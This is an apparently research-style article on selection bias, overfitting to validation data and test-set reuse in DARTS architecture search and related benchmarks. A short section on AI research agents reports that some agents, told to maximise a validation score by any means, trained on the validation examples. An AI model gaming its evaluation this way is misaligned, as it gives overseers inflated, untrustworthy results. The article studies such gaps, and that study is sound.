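When the candidates differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real. Suppose that the true qualities also follow a bell curve. Let σ be the standard deviation of the scores, and let $r$ be the share of their variance that comes from real differences. This share is also the correlation to expect between two separate measurements of the same candidates. On average, the winner's score is $\sigma m_K$ above the mean of all candidates, but its true quality is only $r \sigma m_K$ above it. The inflation is the difference:

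$$(1 - r) \, \sigma \, m_K$$

For the DARTS space, the Kendall's tau of 0.48 between training seeds implies an $r$ of about 0.68. σ is 0.23 points, as found among random architectures. The table gives the results in percentage points, each rounded separately.

| Candidates | Winner's score above average | Winner's true quality above average | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
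| 24 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.24 |

The best of 24 random architectures would therefore appear 0.45 points better than average but actually be about 0.31 points better. These figures are illustrative because they assume normal distributions and equally noisy scores for every architecture.

Yang and colleagues found an average change of 0.13 points between two seeds, which provides a partial check on the noise estimate. If the noise follows a bell curve, the average difference between two runs is 1.13 times $s$, so $s$ is about 0.115 points, compared with the 0.13 estimated from tau. With the smaller value, the inflation for 24 candidates would be 0.11 points instead of 0.14.

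Neither estimate captures all of the noise, because every run used the same 10,000 test images. Suppose that two networks would be equally accurate on all possible images, but that on 200 of these 10,000 exactly one of them is right. The difference between their scores then has a standard deviation of about 14 images, or 0.14 percentage points, due to chance. Some of this variation changes with the seed, so it is already in the estimate of $s$. But if one architecture happens to suit these particular images, it will do so under every seed, and the calculation includes that advantage in the architecture's quality. The inflation relative to new images is therefore probably somewhat larger than the table shows, and retraining the networks and testing them on the same images can't show how much larger.

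### Compared with the gaps between methods

An inflation of 0.14 points matters because search methods differ by similarly small amounts. The published second-order and first-order DARTS results differ by 0.24 points. Li and Talwalkar's rerun of DARTS had an error 0.14 points below the average of their six random searches with weight sharing, and the published DARTS accuracy is 0.21 points above that of the average random architecture.

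The eight search methods that Yang and colleagues compared also scored close together on CIFAR-10, with relative improvements over random architectures of 0.74%, 0.52%, 0.44%, 0.43%, 0.32% (DARTS), 0.18%, 0.01% and −0.48%. Four of the seven gaps between adjacent methods are 0.14 points or less. Each figure is an average over all eight of a method's searches, so picking a winner has not inflated it. Inflating the DARTS figure alone by 0.14 points would have moved DARTS from fifth place to third.

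Picking the best candidate inflates only the score used to pick it. The inflation comes from lucky seeds and lucky images, so retraining the winner with new seeds and testing it on new images removes it. The published DARTS accuracy of 97.24% comes from ten new training runs, tested on images that Liu and colleagues say they did not use for selection, so their choice among four cells should not have inflated it.

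### When a better score means a worse choice

In the bell-curve example, trying more candidates always helps on average. Going from 24 to 100 raises the winner's score by 0.13 points and its true quality by 0.09. But further search can also make the choice worse, as Cawley and Talbot (2010) found in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*. They studied kernel classifiers, which label a new example by its similarity to the training examples. They generated 1,000 datasets of 64 examples each and tuned a classifier's settings on each one to minimise its cross-validation error, the average error on examples left out of training. That error kept falling, but the true error fell for about 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose as the tuning began to fit random quirks of the sample.

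This problem got worse when there were more settings to tune. On 13 standard datasets, Cawley and Talbot compared a classifier that had two settings with a flexible version that had a separate setting for every input feature. The flexible version could reproduce the simple one, so its best possible error was at least as low. After tuning, it had a better cross-validation score on 11 of the datasets but a higher test error on 10. On a heart disease dataset with 13 features, the flexible version had a lower cross-validation loss than the simple one (37.0 vs. 42.6) but a higher test error (22.8% vs. 16.7%).

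They also measured how much this can distort published results. Researchers commonly tune a classifier once on all the data, then estimate its error by cross-validation with those settings. Compared with repeating the tuning for every split, this shortcut made the error look lower on all 13 datasets, by 0.02 to 1.19 points, even though they tuned only two settings. The bias was largest on breast cancer data, where three classifiers differed by only 0.22 points in a fair comparison.

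This kind of bias is larger for some methods than for others, so comparing them does not cancel it out. In one test, Cawley and Talbot found that another shortcut helped the least reliable tuning procedures most. But their datasets had only 140 to 1,300 training examples, so their scores were much noisier than scores on the 25,000 images of the DARTS validation half.

Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, separate the inflated score from the damage it does. They call the gap between the winner's validation error and its true error meta-overfitting. This gap alone is harmless if the right candidate won. Overtuning is the accuracy lost by replacing an earlier leader with a worse one:

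$$\text{overtuning} = E(\lambda_T) - \min_{t \le T} E(\lambda_t)$$

Here $\lambda_t$ is the candidate with the lowest validation error after $t$ trials, and $E$ is its true error. Suppose the first such candidate has a true error of 10%, a later one has 8%, and the final one has 8.5% with a validation error of 7.5%. The meta-overfitting is 1 point and the overtuning is 0.5 points. The search reduced the true error by 2 points and then lost a quarter of that gain, so the relative overtuning is 0.25. A value above 1 means the final candidate is worse than the first.

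Schneider and colleagues calculated this ratio for runs from seven large studies. They left out the 38.5% of runs that had barely improved on the first candidate, because the ratio is unstable for them. Among the rest, about 60% had no overtuning, 70% had a relative value below 0.1, and 10% ended up worse than they started. One study had almost no overtuning, while two had it in more than half of their runs.

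Selection bias probably makes these figures somewhat too high. The calculation uses test errors because the true errors are unknown, and the lowest of several noisy test errors tends to be too low. Even if all the leaders were equally good, the final one would usually have a higher test error than the lowest in the group.

A stronger search method may also gain less than its validation scores suggest. *Local Search is a Remarkably Strong Baseline for Neural Architecture Search* (2020) compared two evolutionary algorithms with local search, which improves an architecture through small changes. The evolutionary algorithms found architectures with better validation scores, but they lost this lead on the test images between 100 and 18,000 evaluations, even though no network had trained on the validation images. After 100,000 evaluations, the methods did not differ significantly.

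### Why gradient search is a harder case

Picking from a list involves a known number of scores, but DARTS has no such number because it adjusts one blend of operations instead of scoring separate candidates. It makes about 19,500 updates to 224 architecture parameters, and each update follows the slope of the loss on 64 validation images. That slope reflects both what helps on images in general and the peculiarities of those 64. Over 50 epochs, each validation image contributes to about 50 updates, so the blend can gradually adapt to the validation half.

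The formula for the expected maximum also assumes that the list of candidates is fixed in advance, whereas each DARTS blend depends on the validation results of earlier ones. However, successive blends are very similar and make nearly the same errors, so 19,500 updates give far fewer chances of a lucky score than 19,500 unrelated candidates would.

A guarantee can avoid the question of how many candidates the search tried by covering every candidate it could have returned. *Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) points out that this larger number is the right one whenever the search depends on the validation data. For $M$ possible candidates and $n$ validation images, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, give a standard bound. With a probability of at least 95%, the validation accuracy of every candidate is within

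$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M / 0.05)}{2n}}$$

of its true accuracy. The weights must not depend on the validation images, so the bound applies to DARTS cells that someone retrains from scratch on the training half.

The validation half has already influenced all four cells from four DARTS searches, so the guarantee has to cover all 1.1 × 10<sup>18</sup> architectures in the space, not just those four. With 25,000 validation images, it limits the error to 3.0 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for one architecture chosen in advance. The bound only roughly triples because it depends on the logarithm of $M$, the number of architectures. But 3 points is still far more than the differences between good cells.

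Counting doesn't work for the supernet itself, because α can take infinitely many values. Oymak, Li and Soltanolkotabi (2021), in *Generalization Guarantees for Neural Architecture Search with Train-Validation Split*, replace the count with an effective number of architecture parameters, $h$. For DARTS this is at most 224. They prove that, with a probability of at least $1 - 2e^{-t}$, the validation loss and the true loss differ by no more than

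$$\sqrt{\frac{C(\bar{h} + t)}{n}}, \qquad \bar{h} = h \log\left(\frac{C' L \, \Gamma \, n}{h}\right)$$

for all values of α at once. $C$ and $C'$ are constants, and $t$ sets how certain the guarantee is. The theorem requires $n$ to be at least $\bar{h} + t$, so the validation images must outnumber the effective architecture parameters, apart from a logarithmic factor. It also makes these assumptions:

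- The training and validation images are independent draws from the same source.
- A small change in α changes the trained network's outputs by at most $L$ times as much.
- A small change in the outputs changes the loss by at most $\Gamma$ times as much, and extreme losses are rare.

If the search then finds an α whose validation loss is close to the lowest possible, its true loss is also close to the lowest possible. The gap in true loss is at most twice the bound plus the gap in validation loss.

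The theorem doesn't give a usable margin for DARTS because $C$ and $L$ are unknown. DARTS has about 112 validation images for each architecture parameter, so even with $C$ and the logarithm set to 1, the bound on the loss would be about 0.09, which is too coarse to separate similar architectures.

The theorem also assumes that the weights come from training with a fixed α on the training images alone. But DARTS uses the validation images to update α throughout training, so the weights depend on α's earlier values and, through them, on the validation images.

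Oymak and colleagues tested their prediction by running the DARTS search on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 training images and between 20 and 1,000 validation images, averaging five runs. With 100 or fewer validation images, the search overfitted the validation set. By about 250, the gap between validation and test error had shrunk sharply. The gap grew with the number of epochs, and they suspect this happened because the trained network became more sensitive to α.

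DARTS normally uses 100 times that many validation images, so ordinary overfitting of α is probably small. But the theorem and the experiment concern only the supernet, so neither rules out collapse.

### Validation gaps in AI research agents

AI research agents are language models that write and run machine-learning experiments. Like DARTS, they choose by validation score, but they search a much wider space that includes data preparation and training recipes as well as architectures. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) tested such agents on past Kaggle contests, which award medals for the most accurate models. Over 24 hours, an existing agent's validation results kept improving while its test results levelled off and then fell slightly.

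Choosing each search's final model by test score instead of validation score would have raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. This overstates the loss from choosing by validation score, because using the same test score to pick the model and decide the medal introduces selection bias. Submitting the three models with the best validation scores and counting the best result recovered about 10 points, but that figure has the same bias.

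In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) argue that the decline came from noisy evaluation, not from memorised validation data. The earlier agents had calculated their own scores, often on different splits of the data for different models, so a model could win because its split was easy. On a fixed split, unusually easy or hard examples affect all the candidates in much the same way, so luck has less effect on which one is chosen.

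Their new system fixed the split in advance, hid the labels from the agents and calculated every score itself. The table shows the average percentile rank of its models among the human contestants:

| Evaluation | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Agents score their own models | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Fixed and hidden | 71.8 | 76.0 |

This comparison can't show how much of the gain came from less noise, because the system changed several things at once. Bugs had also made some of the agents' own scores wrong, and one bug produced perfect validation results. In a more specific test, Hambardzumyan and colleagues chose the final model using either the data that had guided the search or data the search had never used. The results were almost the same, so the agents had hardly overfitted the search data. Choosing by test score would still have improved the result by about 4 percentile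 points.

Bertran and colleagues also found small gaps between validation and holdout accuracy in ordinary use. Their agents could submit up to 50 models and learned only whether each one beat the best so far. The gaps ranged from 0.0 to 1.9 percentage points on five classification datasets, including CIFAR-10. Some of that is chance, because two scores near 95% would typically differ by about 0.4 points without any selection when each set has 5,000 images, as on CIFAR-10.

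The gaps between validation and holdout scores became large when the agents could see the validation examples and were told to maximise the validation score by any means. Some agents trained on those examples. The validation score reached a new best 102 times, and in 38 of those cases it was more than 10% better than the holdout score.

To explain why ordinary search did so little harm, Bertran and colleagues tested how much information a successful strategy contains. They compressed the strategies from another set of ordinary searches into prompts of at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), which are too short to hold much detail about the peculiarities of a validation set. They then gave each prompt to a new agent with no access to the validation data. The new agent came within 5% of the original validation result, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases.

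A DARTS architecture also takes only about 60 bits to specify, since there are 1.1 × 10<sup>18</sup> possibilities. That is roughly the information in eight typed characters. Discretisation and retraining discard the supernet's weights and the exact values of α, along with any other information they held from the validation half.

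## Where do DARTS experiments reuse data, and does it matter?

CIFAR-10 has only 60,000 images, and a DARTS experiment uses many of them more than once. Some kinds of reuse can lead the search to a worse cell, which lowers the test accuracy, but the reported figure is still a fair measure of the network. Other kinds make the reported accuracy higher than the network would achieve on new images.

### Choosing a cell on images that shaped it

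Liu and colleagues use the same 25,000 validation images for every update to α and again to choose among the four retrained cells. All four searches have adapted to these images, so the cells' validation accuracies are probably slightly too high. This does little harm to the choice because the accuracies are inflated by about the same amount. If one search had fitted these particular images more closely than the other searches did, its cell could be chosen over a better one, which would lower the final test accuracy.

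The reuse affects comparisons made on the validation half. Liu and colleagues plot the validation accuracy of retrained DARTS cells beside that of NASNet-A, AmoebaNet-A and the ENAS cell. Only the DARTS searches had adjusted α on exactly these images, so the plot slightly favours DARTS.

Results on Penn Treebank give a rough idea of the size of this effect. If DARTS had overfitted the validation text, its cells should do relatively worse on the test text than cells from random search. The table combines results from Liu and colleagues with the reruns by Li and Talwalkar:

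| Cell | Validation perplexity | Test perplexity | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARTS, second-order | 58.1 | 55.7 | 2.4 |
| DARTS, first-order | 60.2 | 57.6 | 2.6 |
| DARTS, rerun | 58.2 | 55.9 | 2.3 |
| Best of eight random cells | 61.8 | 59.4 | 2.4 |
| Random search with early stopping | 58.6 | 56.4 | 2.2 |
| Random search with weight sharing | 57.8 | 55.5 | 2.3 |

Every cell scores better on the test text than on the validation text. Overfitting to the validation text would shrink this gap, but the gap is no smaller for DARTS than for random search. With so few cells, the comparison could still miss an effect of 0.1 or 0.2.

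### Retraining on images from the search

The final training run uses all 50,000 training images, including the half that the search used for validation. It starts from random weights, so only the choice of cell carries over from the search. Doubling the training data raises test accuracy by producing a better network, and networks built from other methods' cells train on the same 50,000 images.

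A cell might still gain something from being trained on the images that shaped it. ImageNet results put a limit on this gain, because some researchers have searched both on ImageNet itself and on CIFAR-10. Li, Khodak and colleagues (2020), in *Geometry-Aware Gradient Algorithms for Neural Architecture Search*, did so with GAEA, a different rule for updating the operations' shares, which they added to PC-DARTS. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *STACNAS*, did so with a two-stage search. These are the ImageNet top-1 errors:

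| Method | Cell found on CIFAR-10 | Cell found on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| PC-DARTS | 25.1% | 24.2% |
| PC-DARTS with GAEA | 24.3% | 24.0% |
| StacNAS | 24.4% | 24.2% |

Searching on ImageNet lowered the error by 0.2 to 0.9 points. Some of that gain must come from searching on the kind of image the network is tested on, so reusing particular images probably accounts for less than the full gain. StacNAS searched on the full ImageNet training set and gained the least. GAEA searched on only an eighth of it, so most of the images in its final training had not been used to choose the cell.

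The more practical problem is that a final run on all 50,000 images leaves none for validation. Unless researchers have kept some images apart, the test set is the only data they can use to compare training settings or decide when to stop.

### Fitting α and w to the same images

DARTS trains w on one half of the data and α on the other. Liu and colleagues also tried searches without this split. In one, they updated α and w in turn on all 50,000 images. The best of four cells had a test error of 4.16 ± 0.16%, worse than the 3.29% of their random baseline. In another, they updated α and w simultaneously, and the best cell had a test error of 3.56 ± 0.10%.

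"DARTS: Differentiable Architecture Search" suggests that the architecture parameters α may overfit the training images when they are learned on the same images as the network weights. An operation with many weights can reduce the training loss by memorising images, so the search may choose that operation even if it is no better on new images. This would lower the final test accuracy rather than inflate it.

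Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation, and their results don't fit it especially well. Both experiments used the same images to train the weights and the search scores, yet the errors differ by 0.60 points. The way the search makes its updates must matter too, unless the difference comes from which cells the searches happened to find. The two cells also had slightly fewer weights than the usual DARTS cell (3.1 and 3.0 million, compared with 3.3 million), so the searches had not just picked the largest operations.

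Later researchers have had much better results with single-level search, in which α and w both minimise the training loss:

$$\min_{w, \, \alpha} \; \mathcal{L}_{train}(w, \alpha)$$

Li, Zhang and colleagues compared this with the usual bilevel search on CIFAR-10. The table shows mean test errors, which they report over eight searches with one final training run each:

| Search | Bilevel | Single-level |
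|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 2.97 ± 0.32% | 2.74 ± 0.12% |
| With grouped operations | 2.82 ± 0.26% | 2.68 ± 0.10% |
| With grouped operations and a deeper supernet | 2.73 ± 0.23% | 2.48 ± 0.08% |

StacNAS groups operations that produce similar outputs, such as the 3×3 and 5×5 separable convolutions. If both compete on the same edge, they split the weight that one of them would have had alone, and a less useful operation can win. StacNAS therefore lets one operation from each group compete first, then chooses among the members of the winning group. The deeper supernets have 14 cells in the first stage and 20 in the second, which makes them about as hard to train as the final network.

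Single-level search had a lower mean error in every row, and its error varied less between searches. The 0.25-point gap in the last row is nearly three times its standard error. But the comparison changes two things at once, because without a split the weights also train on twice as many images. Li, Zhang and colleagues think the number of training images matters most on CIFAR-100, where each class has 500 and DARTS trains the weights on just 250 of them. The original DARTS search filled its cells with skip connections on CIFAR-100.

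They also saw single-level search fail. With an eight-cell supernet, one search chose only 3×3 separable convolutions, and the resulting cell performed worse than one with two skip connections. When they increased the depth to 20 cells, skip connections reappeared. They conclude that the failure came from the difference in depth between the supernet and the final network, not from overfitting. A deeper supernet has more weights to memorise images with, so the improvement is evidence against overfitting as the main cause.

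By contrast, *GOLD-NAS* (2020) reports that single-level search becomes stable on CIFAR-10 with cutout or other distortions of the training images, or on a large dataset such as ImageNet. Both are standard remedies for overfitting, so Liu and colleagues may have been right about overfitting in their own experiments.

#### The largest gains from removing the split

Li, Khodak and colleagues argue that the architecture parameters, α, are more like the network's weights, w, than like training settings such as the learning rate. Changing α alters the network's loss immediately, whereas changing the learning rate affects the loss only after retraining. On this view, a search can learn α from the training images in the same way as it learns w.

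Their method, GAEA, drops the softmax and updates the shares directly:

$$p_k \leftarrow \frac{p_k \, e^{-\eta g_k}}{\sum_j p_j \, e^{-\eta g_j}}$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of operation $k$, $g_k$ is the slope of the loss with respect to that share, and η is the step size. Suppose two operations each have a share of 0.5, with slopes of −1 and 1. With a step size of 0.1, the shares become 0.55 and 0.45 after one update, and 0.88 and 0.12 after ten updates with the same slopes. The rule tends to settle quickly on one operation per edge, so discretisation changes the network less.

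The researchers tested first-order DARTS and GAEA on NAS-Bench-201, with and without the split. They searched on CIFAR-10 and looked up each chosen architecture's test accuracy on two datasets:

| Search | Test dataset | α on a separate half | α and w on the same images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARTS | CIFAR-10 | 54.30 ± 0.00% | 84.39 ± 3.82% |
| DARTS | CIFAR-100 | 15.32 ± 0.00% | 54.81 ± 7.08% |
| GAEA | CIFAR-10 | 91.63 ± 2.57% | 94.10 ± 0.29% |
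| GAEA | CIFAR-100 | 68.39 ± 4.47% | 72.60 ± 0.89% |

Removing the split raised the accuracy of DARTS on CIFAR-10 by 30 points, but it was still well below the 93.70% of ordinary random search, so the split is not the only problem. GAEA without the split came within 0.3 points of the best architecture in the table.

Like the TSE-DARTS results, these gains fit the explanation that collapse comes from overfitted convolutions. But a search without the split may rate convolutions too highly, as in the eight-cell StacNAS search. *MiLeNAS* (2020) combines the two objectives and weights the validation loss by a number λ. When λ is zero, the search is single-level, and as λ grows, the search approaches the bilevel one. In the paper's experiments, the mixture reached a lower validation error than bilevel search in a third of the time.

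Single-level search is also easier to analyse. Li, Khodak and colleagues prove that a version of their method gets close to a point where no small change to α or w would reduce the training loss. The number of updates needed to get within ε of such a point, by a suitable measure, grows in proportion to 1/ε². Comparable results for bilevel search need strong assumptions, such as a single best set of weights for every α. The single-level proof covers only the training loss, so it doesn't guarantee that the chosen network will do well on new images.

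Hou, Jin and Chen (2021), in *Single-DARTS*, attribute collapse to bilevel optimisation itself. They update α and w with the same batch of images and report much more stable searches. *Single-level Optimization For Differential Architecture Search* (2020) similarly argues that removing the split is enough, without the extra techniques that other single-level methods add. The bilevel form is still a standard way to describe the problem, including in *A Review of Bilevel Optimization* (2025).

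### Choosing on the test images

Using the test images to choose a cell, a training setting or a training run inflates the reported accuracy. Liu and colleagues state that they avoided this, but Li and Talwalkar are less clear about whether they avoided it in their own CIFAR-10 experiments.

Their random search with weight sharing scores thousands of architectures with the shared weights. They describe the images used for this in three ways:

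- The general description of the method refers to "a separate held out dataset".
- The CIFAR-10 section has them evaluating the architectures "on the test set".
- The appendix refers to the validation set and gives the most detail. They scored each architecture on ten small batches, took the best ten of every 1,000, and scored those on the full validation set.

The mention of the test set is probably a slip. Li and Talwalkar's later paper on GAEA, written with Khodak and others, describes the same method as choosing architectures by validation data. Slides by another group, *Benchmarking and Dissecting One-Shot Neural Architecture Search* (2019), describe a search of this type that ranks architectures by validation error on ten batches. Even if the scores came from test images, the effect on the final result would be small, because shared-weight accuracy is only loosely related to accuracy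 after retraining.

The evidence of test-set selection is better at the next stage. Li and Talwalkar took the four cells from each set of searches, retrained them for 600 epochs, and reported the results in their tables as test errors. They used these results to choose both the settings for random search and the cell for the final evaluation. They retrained 20 random-search cells across five groups of settings, and the best had an error of 2.83%.

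Li and Talwalkar then trained that cell with ten seeds and got a mean error of 2.85%. The new seeds remove any luck in the original training run, but the cell may still happen to suit these 10,000 test images. Given the earlier estimates of noise in the DARTS space, such a fit probably lowers the error by less than 0.1 percentage points. The DARTS rerun has a similar but slightly smaller advantage, since its cell was the best of four. Five later repetitions of random search with the same settings had a mean error of 2.93%. The run that led Li and Talwalkar to choose those settings was the best of the six, which would happen by chance one time in six.

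#### Reporting the best run

Many papers list the lowest test error from several runs, which is also a choice made on the test images. It makes the result look better by more than 0.1 points in each of these cases on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Mean test error | Best run | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARTS, rerun | 2.78 ± 0.12% | 2.62% | 0.16 |
| Random search with weight sharing | 2.85 ± 0.08% | 2.71% | 0.14 |
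| PC-DARTS with GAEA | 2.50 ± 0.06% | 2.39% | 0.11 |
| StacNAS | 2.48 ± 0.08% | 2.33% | 0.15 |

The differences are about as large as chance would produce with eight or ten runs, so the best run adds almost nothing to the mean and standard deviation. It can mislead when it is compared with another method's mean. For example, Li, Khodak and colleagues list an error of 2.50% for both P-DARTS and their own PC-DARTS with GAEA, but the P-DARTS figure is a best result and theirs is a mean.

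Li and Talwalkar rely on a best run for one of their main conclusions, that random search with early stopping does at least as well as ENAS, which has an error of 2.89% on CIFAR-10. The random search's best run had a lower error than ENAS (2.85%), but its mean error was higher (3.03%).

Reporting the best epoch, as Gandhi and colleagues do, also inflates the result, in their case by 0.11 points.

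#### Test images under another name

Test-set selection is easier to overlook when researchers call the test images "validation" data. Li, Zhang and colleagues list a 2.48 ± 0.08% error for StacNAS in their table of test errors, then call the same figure a "validation error" when they compare it with the 2.53% to 2.74% errors from supernets of other depths. StacNAS uses all 50,000 training images in the search, so this comparison probably used the test set. The researchers say they chose the depths by how much gradients from different batches conflict, which doesn't require test images. If the errors also influenced the choice, the 2.48% is slightly too low.

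*Searching in DARTS search space*, a tutorial for Microsoft's automated machine-learning toolkit NNI, also labels CIFAR-10's 10,000 official test images as validation images. It describes the dataset as having 50,000 training images and no test set. NNI's list of inputs for its DARTS search also describes "dataset_valid" as a "Dataset for testing".

The tutorial splits the training images in half for the search, as Liu and colleagues do, so the test images don't influence α. But the "validation accuracy" in the final training is measured on the test set, so someone who uses it to tune that training may not realise they are tuning on test images.

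### A test set that the whole field shares

Researchers can also overfit a test set collectively, even if each group uses it only once, because they read one another's results and build on the methods with the best test accuracy. The CIFAR-10 test images have been the same since 2009, so the published methods may have adapted to them. This would make reported accuracies too high, and could favour methods that happen to suit these images.

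In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and ran a wide range of published models on them. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

But the order of the models stayed almost the same, and gains on the old images went with larger gains on the new ones. If collective overfitting had caused the drop, the most recent models should have lost the most, because they came after years of selection on the old images. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were probably slightly harder. So the original test sets still seem a good guide to large differences between models.

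This doesn't show that a difference of 0.1 points is real. The CIFAR-10 models in the study differed in accuracy by more than ten points, while the 214 random architectures from the DARTS space differed by at most 1.4. A ranking can be reliable across the wider range even if the order of models with similar accuracy is mostly chance.

The new CIFAR-10 test set is also too small to settle the question. It has about 2,000 images, so 0.1 points is two images. Suppose two equally good networks disagree on 80 of them, with exactly one network right each time. The difference between their scores would have a standard deviation of about nine images, or 0.45 points. At that rate of disagreement, it would take about 160,000 images for a difference of 0.1 points to be twice its standard error. *sharpDARTS* (2019) reports results for its searched networks on both this set and the original, which is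 useful for detecting a large drop but not small differences between cells.

New images of the same kind also cannot show whether a method has become too specialised to one dataset. Results on other datasets are more informative, and Liu and colleagues provide an example with their recurrent cell. They found it on Penn Treebank and also trained it on WikiText-2, a larger collection of text from Wikipedia. The table compares its test perplexity with that of the ENAS cell and of an LSTM, a standard hand-designed recurrent network, with added skip connections:

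| Network | Penn Treebank | WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|
| DARTS cell | 55.7 | 69.6 |
| ENAS cell | 58.6 | 70.4 |
| LSTM with skip connections | 58.3 | 65.9 |

DARTS beats the LSTM by 2.6 perplexity points on Penn Treebank but loses to it by 3.7 on WikiText-2, and its lead over ENAS shrinks from 2.9 to 0.8. Liu and colleagues suggest that Penn Treebank may be too small to search on. They kept most of their Penn Treebank training settings for WikiText-2, which may have worsened the results of both searched cells, so we can't attribute the reversal to the choice of cell alone.

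## What would a reliable evaluation look like?

Most papers on DARTS variants compare methods in the original DARTS search space. In *confopt*, Jha, Moradian and colleagues (2025) tested whether the rankings hold when the space changes. They wrote a software library of the same name, in which different methods share the same code, and used it to build DARTS-Bench-Suite, a set of nine variants of the DARTS space.

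The variants combine three network shapes with three sets of candidate operations. The three new supernets have about a million weights each:

| Shape | Cells | Channels | Edges per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original DARTS supernet | 8 | 16 | 14 |
| Wide | 4 | 18 | 14 |
| Deep | 16 | 7 | 14 |
| Single cell | 1 | 26 | 44 |

The first set of operations is the usual one, the second leaves out the skip connection, and the third adds an extra skip connection alongside every operation that has weights.

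The final network is the same size as the supernet, which removes the size gap between search and final training. Jha and colleagues also split CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images in half. The search uses one half, with 12,500 images for w and 12,500 for α, and the final network trains on the other. A cell therefore can't benefit from training on the images used to choose it.

For each method in each variant, the researchers ran the search three times and kept one architecture. They then trained it from scratch nine times, once with each combination of three learning rates and three strengths of the penalty on large weights.

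### Rankings that change with the search space

The comparison covered DARTS, PC-DARTS, Fair DARTS, SmoothDARTS, OLES, DrNAS and GDAS, which samples one operation per edge at a time instead of blending them all. The table shows test accuracy averaged over the nine training settings:

| Variant | DARTS | Rank of DARTS among seven | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide, usual operations | 87.63% | 4 | GDAS, 88.30% |
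| Wide, no skips | 87.74% | 6 | GDAS, 88.69% |
| Wide, added skips | 83.54% | 7 | PC-DARTS, 88.39% |
| Deep, usual operations | 84.92% | 4 | OLES, 86.45% |
| Deep, no skips | 81.19% | 3 | DrNAS, 83.04% |
| Deep, added skips | 81.44% | 1 | DARTS, 81.44% |
| Single cell, usual operations | 76.04% | 7 | PC-DARTS, 86.84% |
| Single cell, no skips | 72.00% | 7 | DrNAS, 86.39% |
| Single cell, added skips | 83.74% | 6 | PC-DARTS, 85.60% |

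Five of the seven methods have the highest average in at least one variant. DARTS has the highest in one variant and the lowest in three. Where it ranks first, it leads PC-DARTS by only 0.06 percentage points, and PC-DARTS is ahead (88.84% to 88.34%) if the methods are compared on their best training settings instead of their averages.

The rankings from different variants agree only weakly, with an average Spearman correlation of about 0.23 between pairs. A method's rank in one variant is therefore a poor predictor of its rank in another. But across all nine variants, DrNAS and GDAS have average ranks of 2.7 and 2.8, compared with 5.0 for DARTS and 5.8 for SmoothDARTS. If the methods were equally good, average ranks this uneven would arise by chance only about one time in 100.

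The training settings also affect the ranking. The highest learning rate combined with the strongest weight penalty was best for 53 of the 63 architectures. The other ten did best with the same learning rate and a weaker penalty. Since the most successful setting used the highest value tested for both, a better one may lie outside the tested range. The original DARTS learning rate was probably too low here because Jha and colleagues trained on batches of 512 images instead of 96, and larger batches usually need a higher rate.

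Six of the nine settings used a learning rate that was never best, so averaging over all nine may favor cells that do well with a poor setting. In the deep variant with the usual operations, Fair DARTS is fifth by average accuracy but first by best accuracy. The setting for each best accuracy was chosen using the test images, but this should inflate the figures only slightly, because nearly every architecture has the same best setting.

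The study's main weakness is that each table entry describes a single architecture, trained with one random seed. The published ± values cover the nine training settings, so they don't show how much another search would change the result. Jha and colleagues also chose among the three searches by the supernet's validation loss, the kind of score that Liu and colleagues warn against. Some changes in rank could come from an unlucky choice, especially in the wide variant with the usual operations, where all seven methods are within 1.8 points of each other.

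The networks are also small, and all the results are for CIFAR-10. The best network reached 91.88% accuracy, far below the 97.24% of the full-size DARTS network. Using the same network size for search and evaluation shows whether a method finds a good cell for that size. Anyone building a much larger network also needs to know whether the cell works well at the larger size.

Small networks make it practical to repeat training runs. The 567 final training runs took about 1,320 GPU-hours, or 2.3 hours each, compared with 18 to 36 hours for one full DARTS network.

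### Making results comparable

In *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search*, Lindauer and Hutter (2019) list 14 practices that would make results from different papers easier to compare and reproduce. They define a benchmark as a dataset with a fixed test split, a search space, and runnable training code with its settings. By this definition, two papers that both use CIFAR-10 may use different benchmarks.

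They advise researchers to release their code as it is, because those who wait to tidy it often never release it. The DARTS release is good in this respect, but they note that it lacks the settings for the 100-epoch training used to choose among the four cells.

The list also deals with hidden costs. Suppose a method runs $k$ searches and briefly retrains each resulting cell to choose one. The full cost of a trained network is then

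$$k \, (T_{search} + T_{valid}) + T_{final}$$

where the three times are for one search, one short retraining and the final training. This is how the total of 6.5 GPU-days for DARTS comes about. Lindauer and Hutter would also count the time spent tuning the search's own settings on a new dataset, since otherwise people just tune the search by hand instead of designing the network by hand.

They recommend random sampling and random search as baselines. One way to report the comparison with random sampling is Yang and colleagues' metric, relative improvement over random architectures.

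In their list, Lindauer and Hutter recommend several runs with different seeds, but they don't expect many from weight-sharing methods like DARTS, whose searches take a lot of computation. A table of results can replace the final training, but the search still has to be run. Yet DARTS searches vary enough that a few runs may not show which of two methods is better.

### Cheaper and less noisy scores

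NAS-Bench-301, the surrogate benchmark for the DARTS space, saves compute by predicting the result of the final training instead of running it. *Surrogate NAS Benchmarks* (Zela, Siems and colleagues, 2020) compares several models for making these predictions. White and colleagues list the benchmark under its newer name, Surr-NAS-Bench-DARTS.

A model can predict an architecture's accuracy better than a single training run can, because it learns from many similar architectures and the luck in individual runs partly averages out. Zela, Siems and colleagues tested this by training 500 architectures five times each. On average, one training run differed from the mean of the other four by 0.138 percentage points, while the best model's prediction differed by 0.113.

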